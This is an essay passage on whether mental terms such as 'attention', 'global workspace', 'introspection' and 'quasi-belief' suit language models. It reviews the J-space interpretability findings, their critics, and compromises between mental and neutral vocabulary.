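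J = average of (change in final vector ÷ small change in this layer's vector)

The average covers many positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying a vector by J and applying the model's usual output step ranks the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Averaging filters out effects that don't hold across prompts. If a change in one direction affects the score for "France" by 3, 2 and 4 in three prompts, the average is 3, and the direction counts as a general tendency to say "France". If the effects are 3, −3 and 0, the average is 0. The J-space consists of the vectors that combine a small number of these word directions.

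The researchers then changed the contents of the J-space. When a model processed a Spanish passage, its J-space contained "Spanish", which they replaced with "French". The model then output "French" when asked to name the language and "Franc" when asked for the currency used before the euro, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In other tests, the J-space contained the steps of a calculation that the model did not write out. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in order. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but did worse at reasoning that required several steps.

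Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the difference between the few things a person is aware of and the many things the brain does automatically. They take no position on subjective experience, and they don't claim the model has everything the theory ascribes to the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and information moves through it in one direction, whereas the brain's workspace depends on loops.

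Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept the term "global workspace" but separate three claims that a reader could take it to make.

| Claim | What would have to be true | Their view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some of the model's information is available for report and flexible reasoning, and most isn't | Strong |
| Privileged stream | The available information forms a unified whole, for instance because it competes for limited space | Suggestive but inconclusive |
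| Workspace in the theory's full sense | The stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them | Modules not shown, and a different kind of broadcasting |

They also coin "W-space" for the true workspace in a language model, if there is one, so that they can ask how well the J-space approximates it. The approximation is probably imperfect, because the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. For example, the model may have a single concept for "sheepdog", but the method would miss it because the word takes two tokens.

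The neutral name "J-space" hasn't stopped researchers from noticing the resemblance to a global workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, use "J-space" throughout and list five correspondences with the human workspace, then the differences. Having two names makes their comparison easier to follow. It would be hard even to ask whether the J-space is a global workspace if "global workspace" were the only name for what Gurnee and colleagues found.

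Besides recording a similarity, the borrowed name pointed to a theory and the experiments that came with it. One test that Dehaene and Naccache suggested asks people to avoid an obvious response. Gurnee and colleagues adapted it by giving the model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asking it to name either the country or a different one. When they removed "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name France when asked for the country, but when asked for a different one, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. The result fits the theory's claim that deliberate control needs the workspace and automatic responses don't.

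In the theory, attention selects what gets into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that copy information from the J-space to other positions more faithfully than they copy other information, and they call these "broadcast heads". If the finding holds up, these heads help to send information out, a job that "passing on information" describes better than "attention" does. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues want stronger evidence, because the reported scores are averages and might hide heads that carry only fragments of the J-space.

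### Critics of the workspace name

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, thinks the borrowed name "global workspace" makes a result about reporting look like a result about consciousness. Traditional definitions of a global workspace include separate modules and loops, so they exclude transformers. Hoel argues that Gurnee and colleagues dropped those requirements and kept the ones that naturally accompany the ability to report something. He suggests that the J-space could as well be called an "inner monologue", or described plainly as a fairly constant transformation of internal processing into output.

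His deeper objection is that some theories of consciousness can't be properly tested. Researchers usually check these theories against people's reports. If a theory defines conscious information as whatever is available for report, its predictions and the evidence come from the same source, so the evidence can never contradict the predictions. This would be a serious problem for anyone who used the J-space to show that a model has experiences, but it is less of a problem for the claims Gurnee and colleagues make about function. Information that a model can report could have turned out to have no effect on its silent calculations, and the swaps showed that it does affect them.

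Hoel has a stronger argument about the boundaries of the workspace. In the last few layers, the J-space mostly contains the word the model is about to produce, and Gurnee and colleagues exclude those layers from the workspace. They admit that they chose this boundary somewhat after the fact and without a principled definition. Hoel also cites someone else's early analysis of open models, which didn't find the three sharply separated bands of layers seen in Anthropic's main example, though he doesn't want to rely on it too much.

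Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying the insides of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings in one open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. A model could store its intermediate steps in a readable form without having sharply divided layers, so the two results are compatible. Nanda writes of a "cognitive space" or "working memory", finds the evidence for it compelling, and offers no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. The main discovery can therefore be described without the borrowed name, but this leaves the question about consciousness open.

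Izak Tait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, also prefers "working memory". He argues that a workspace needs parallel units that compete to put information into a shared store and then receive it back, which a standard transformer can't do in one pass. The J-space only holds information steady while the layers process it. In his view the name doesn't change what the J-space is, but "global workspace" makes people think about consciousness, while "working memory" makes them think about cognition. But "working memory" is just as much a mental term as "global workspace". It also invites a comparison with human working memory, which can hold only three or four items. The J-space can contain about 25 active words at once, which seem to amount to about six distinct ideas.

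Writers can still use mental language around a coined label. Anthropic writes, in a summary for general readers, that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without its J-space. The paper's own statement, that the model struggles with more complex internal reasoning, is more modest and more informative.

Another experiment shows how much can depend on such descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" in 82 per cent. Before the same model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the bridge.

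The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, but concede that the words may be a response to the instruction rather than the failure. The neutral description "failure-related words become active after an instruction to suppress a concept" leaves both explanations open. But a reader might miss the possible link with self-monitoring, which is what critics of neutral names fear. To find out whether the link is real, the researchers would have to compare trials in which the model failed to suppress the concept with trials in which it succeeded, and it almost never succeeded with these prompts.

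## Are there workable compromises between mental and neutral names?

Writers can compromise between using "attention" everywhere and never using it. They can define the word, qualify it, use it only after a test justifies it, reserve it for one kind of claim, or switch between it and a plainer term. Suppose a user tells a chatbot their dog's name, changes the subject, and then asks for a poem about the dog. The poem contains the name, and somebody explains, "The model attends to the earlier name and remembers it." Inside the model, the name was still in the context window, and some attention heads gave it a high weight as the model produced the poem.

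### Defining the word

The easiest compromise is to keep the standard terms and explain them where they first appear, as in "The model attends to the earlier name (gives it a large share in a weighted average of information from the text) and remembers it (the name is still in the model's input)." Anyone with access to the model can check both explanations. They leave open whether the large share affected the poem and whether either process resembles anything in a person. Readers also learn the terms they need to search the literature.

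The definition has to be right, which is harder than it looks. LaCroix and colleagues end their paper on strategic polysemy with a translation manual for researchers who talk to journalists and policymakers. It replaces "attention" with "weighted similarity operations", but attention uses similarities to weight the values, rather than weighting the similarities themselves. "Similarity-weighted average" would be shorter and correct. The entry for "agent" describes a model in a control loop "with memory", without specifying what kind.

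A writer can't define every borrowed word. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, sort them by how much caution they need. They see little risk in "memory" and "reinforcement", which have separate histories in psychology and AI, or in "learning" and "behavior", which are broad enough to cover machines. They worry about "rich" terms such as "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute mental states to others), whose use cognitive scientists still dispute.

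They don't classify "attention". Like "memory", it has its own technical definition, but it also has a long and disputed history in psychology, like "perception", so it probably needs to be used carefully. "Memory" is also a less safe word than it was in 2019, because companies now sell chatbots that save notes about their users.

Shevlin and Halina also point out that some rich terms are what philosophers call "thick", meaning that they both describe and evaluate. Calling a program an "agent" may suggest that it can bear responsibility, and saying that it has "imagination" may suggest that it is capable of great insights. Definitions work least well for these words, because they change what a word describes without removing the praise it implies.

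### Adding a qualifier

A qualifier usually stays with its word when someone quotes the sentence, while a definition easily gets lost. But a qualifier only helps if readers can tell how it narrows the word's meaning. In "self-attention", "self" means that the queries, keys and values all come from the same text, whereas one kind of attention in a translation model compares the translation so far with the source sentence. To readers who don't know this, "self-attention" could sound like self-awareness, which is more misleading than "attention" alone.

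Deroy describes a better pair of qualifiers, which Law and Scheutz proposed for robots. Each picks out one part of everyday trust. "Performance-based trust" means expecting a robot to do its job competently, and "relation-based trust" means expecting it to be sincere and ethical.

"Functional" is less clear because its meaning depends on the reader's theory of emotion. Anthropic has suggested that its model Claude may have "functional" emotions, roughly meaning internal states that affect its output as emotions affect people's behaviour, whether or not it feels anything. A functionalist would say that a state that played the full role of fear was fear, while someone who thinks feelings need living cells would say that the model felt no fear at all. A writer can avoid the problem by naming the particular functions the state performs.

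The philosopher David Chalmers gives an exact definition of "quasi-belief" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as that of a system that believes it. Interpretivist philosophers think this is all there is to believing, but most philosophers disagree. Chalmers uses the interpretivists' definition for a new word so that he can discuss how models behave without taking a side.

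Chalmers makes a broader proposal with a similar advantage in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Philosophers call states such as believing or wanting something to be true "propositional attitudes". He suggests the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for a wider class, which could include such states in systems that may not have minds.

Chalmers admits that even simple machines can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has them about the shape of the flat. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term doesn't distinguish a modern chatbot from ELIZA, a very simple one from the 1960s. He adds that a model's quasi-beliefs can reverse when a user tells it to play a villain. Instead of using the term, he suggests saying that models "predict" and "steer".

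These objections show that we learn very little from the statement that a model has quasi-beliefs, though a particular quasi-belief can help us predict what the model will do. If a model quasi-believes that the user's computer runs Windows, we can expect the model to write file paths with backslashes, and to stop doing so if the user mentions a Mac. A more serious problem is that "quasi" suggests "not really" in ordinary English. A reader may take "the model has quasi-beliefs" to mean that it has no beliefs, though Chalmers leaves open whether it does.

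With this prefix, the explanation of the poem becomes "The model quasi-attends to the earlier name and quasi-remembers it." This means only that the model behaves like someone who attended and remembered, whatever its mechanism. A network that mixes tokens with a Fourier transform could quasi-attend, and a chatbot could quasi-remember a name from a saved note. "Quasi-attention" therefore can't replace "attention" as the name of an operation.

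Critics may still reject any qualified term. In a satirical dialogue, *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker who wants to discuss a model's beliefs switches to "probability distribution", then to "belief-like representation", then to "risk representations". The audience objects each time, and objects to the last term on the grounds that models don't feel things. It also interrupts just as the speaker begins to explain what the research looks for.

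### The case of "introspection"

LaCroix and colleagues think hedged terms can do harm because they still suggest a mind while letting the writer disown the suggestion. They call this pattern glosslighting, and one of their examples is "introspection". Under an influential definition, a model introspects when it acquires knowledge from its internal states and not from its training data. In practice, this means the model correctly reports a fact that a stronger model can't work out, even with access to the first model's training data.

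Another research group writes that models can "introspect", in quotation marks, and says in a footnote that words such as "thought" and "metacognition" are not meant to imply consciousness. LaCroix and colleagues compare such disclaimers to the ethics statements that many conferences now require. They say ethics statements signal responsibility but do not address the causes of harm.

Researchers can reply that an operational definition, which specifies what to measure, makes the claim testable. Suppose a model predicts how it would answer 100 new questions and gets 80 right, while a stronger model that has studied the first one's past answers gets 65. The first model seems to have used information about itself that the other lacked. If both had got 80, the experiment would have given no support to the claim of introspection. This reply is a good defence of operational definitions but a poor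 one of scare quotes, because someone who writes only that a model can "introspect" hasn't said what would make the claim false.

LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences often start with everyday words and make them exact. They cite the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted the exact concept to be fruitful, simple and similar to the everyday one, and P. F. Strawson, who objected that Carnap's method merely changes the subject. LaCroix and colleagues think researchers should avoid an operational definition if it risks seriously misleading the public and policymakers. Both sides could probably accept a title like "Models predict their own answers better than other models do", with the word "introspection" left for the discussion.

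The translation manual's entry for "introspection" isn't neutral either. According to the entry, a model does not access its internal states, but generates text that resembles descriptions of them. The comparison between 80 and 65 is meant to help find out whether that is true, so this literal-sounding description assumes the answer, just as a mental name can.

Their general recommendations depend largely on the audience. They ask researchers and developers to prefer literal, technical descriptions, especially when people outside the field are likely to quote the work. They present coining a new term as the alternative to giving a familiar one an extra meaning. They ask journalists to choose words that reflect the mechanism, even if the result is less appealing.

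They still see a use for metaphors among specialists. Learning algorithms drew on psychologists' work on reward, and neuroscientists later used those algorithms to explain how dopamine cells signal the difference between expected and actual rewards. Words such as "reward" and "learning" helped both fields. But people outside a field also come across specialists' papers, and the title *Attention Is All You Need* has probably reached far more people than the formula for attention has.

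### Making the name depend on a test

Researchers could also use a neutral label until a system passes a stated test, then adopt the mental word. This would turn McDermott's burden of proof into a procedure. Before the test, the explanation would be "Token mixing gives the earlier name a high weight, and the name is still in the context; nobody has tested whether the model attends to it or remembers it." Readers would learn both the arithmetic and that a further question is open, which neutral wording often fails to make clear.

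Deroy considers a simpler standard, under which a human term is appropriate only if AI systems really have the property it names. She concludes that public bodies can't defend "trustworthy AI" by that standard, because there is little agreement that AI has the necessary social or moral capacities. She also considers allowing a term if AI systems will probably have the property in the foreseeable future, but finds the forecasts too weak. Even with better forecasts, that rule would permit the kind of hopeful label McDermott complained about.

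A stated test has its own difficulties, as the history of "theory of mind" shows. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Shevlin and Halina explain that an animal could pass many of the tests by following a rule about behaviour, such as "others go to the container where they saw the food being put". Psychologists then designed experiments to rule out such explanations. Forty years later, they were beginning to agree that chimpanzees attribute some mental states to others, though not everyone was convinced.

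In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues presented ToMnet, a network trained only on the behaviour of simulated agents in a simple grid. It passed a false-belief task, which requires predicting what someone will do when they are wrong about the facts. Shevlin and Halina say that psychologists would call this reading behaviour rather than attributing mental states. They consider the result important because it shows that a system can pass the traditional tests by reading behaviour alone.

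If the researchers had agreed beforehand to use the mental name for a mechanism that passed the test, they would have had to use it on weak grounds or break the agreement. Tests therefore need to be open to revision, but this lets a determined critic keep adding requirements. One safeguard is to apply every new requirement to animals and people too.

A test for "attention" could start from Lindsay's description of it as the flexible control of limited resources. Suppose an experimenter gives a model a list of animals and towns and asks it to repeat only the animals. Replacing a town with another town should not change the answer, while replacing an animal should. If the experimenter asks for the towns instead, the pattern should reverse. A model that passes this test can select information and change the selection on request.

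A simple database can do that too, so the test needs more. The experimenter could ask the model to do a second task at the same time. If the two tasks draw on one limited resource, the model should do worse on at least one of them as they get harder. The experimenter should also find the parts of the network that make the selection, and show that disabling them damages selection much more than other abilities. The name would fail the test if adding the second task didn't worsen performance on either task, or if disabling those parts damaged other abilities about as much as selection.

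People could reasonably dispute the requirement of a limit, because a larger model might fail the test by doing both tasks perfectly. Someone who thinks attention is essentially a way to cope with scarcity would accept that result, while someone who thinks it is essentially selection would drop the requirement. The test brings this disagreement about what attention is into the open before anyone has seen the results, though it doesn't resolve it.

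Passing the test would justify saying that the model attends, but not calling the operation "attention". An untrained transformer would fail the test even though it uses the same formula, with random matrices, and a network that doesn't use the formula might pass.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, suggests a gradual standard for the word "belief". He thinks people originally used the word in situations where someone finds something out from the world and adjusts what they say and do. A simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water, but a model that controls a robot with a camera could. Shanahan thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as developers add such capabilities. A gradual standard suits words that people already apply by degrees, but it is easier to exploit than a fixed threshold because any company can claim that its product has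 come far enough.

### Choosing the name by level

The sentence about the dog's name combines different kinds of claims. A writer can separate them by using arithmetical terms for the operation, functional terms for its role, and mental terms only when arguing for a claim about the whole system. The explanation might then be "A head gives the earlier name's vector a weight of 0.67, and so passes on information that the model uses in the poem." This wording gives a number and a role, but leaves open whether the model attends or remembers in any richer sense.

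Each claim needs its own evidence. Anyone with access to the model can read off the weight. To establish the role, an experimenter has to change what the head passes on and see whether the poem changes. A writer who also wants to say that the model remembers the name has to explain what "remembers" means here, for instance that the model can still produce the name after 50 pages of other text, and argue that this counts as remembering.

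Shevlin and Halina give a reason for keeping that last step separate. They note that AI researchers have unusual access to the systems they build, though the researchers can't fully interpret neural networks. But knowing how a machine produces an output doesn't settle whether a psychological concept applies, because scientists still disagree about what underlies perception or theory of mind in adult humans, and more detail about the weights can't resolve that disagreement.

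They also suggest inventing new psychological terms for AI that would describe the system as a whole without implying that it works as a person does. In 2019 machine vision beat people at some tasks in medical imaging. But it needed many more examples than people do, and small changes to a picture could fool it in ways that had no clear parallel in human vision. Calling it "perception" hid this mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Psychologists coined "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning", which are now in everyday speech, so new terms for machines could catch on as well.

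Choosing words by level also addresses much of the worry that neutral names hide similarities to minds, because the functional part of the sentence describes how the system is organised. This is harder for the writer than adding a definition or a prefix, and the distinction between functional and mental words isn't always clear. For example, "selects" and "keeps track of" could be either.

### Using both vocabularies

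In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng recommend a "both-and" approach, in which researchers think about models both in human terms and in other ways. They also want people to examine assumptions as well as words. Applied to names, their advice would let researchers use mental terms to come up with ideas and neutral ones to report findings.

Thinking of a model as something other than a person can suggest new questions. Ibrahim and Cheng give the example of McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that because developers train language models to predict the next token, the models should do worse on tasks and examples that are less probable in text. McCoy and colleagues found such failures even in o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. A researcher who thought of the model as a student taking an exam might not have looked for them.

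Some useful metaphors are neither clearly mental nor clearly neutral. Ibrahim and Cheng praise "role-play", which Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 for behaviour such as deception. The word comes from human life, but it suggests that the model is producing a part that fits the context. That can lead researchers to examine the training text instead of looking for an intention to deceive.

In the case of the poem, a researcher might ask colleagues, "Does the model attend to the earlier name and remember it?" The question makes no claim and may suggest a good experiment. The published result could be "Replacing the name in the conversation changed the name in the poem in 98 of 100 trials," which describes a measured effect and leaves open how the network produced it.

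Keeping mental and neutral names apart takes discipline. In Ibrahim and Cheng's count of papers on language processing, abstracts about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, were among the most likely to contain human-like wording. Interpretability researchers evidently use human terms in published work, not only in private discussion.

The company's help page needs different wording again, because its readers want to know where the name came from and how to remove it. "The name was in your conversation, and the model used it in the poem" explains the source and gives them a good idea of how to remove it, without technical terms from either vocabulary.
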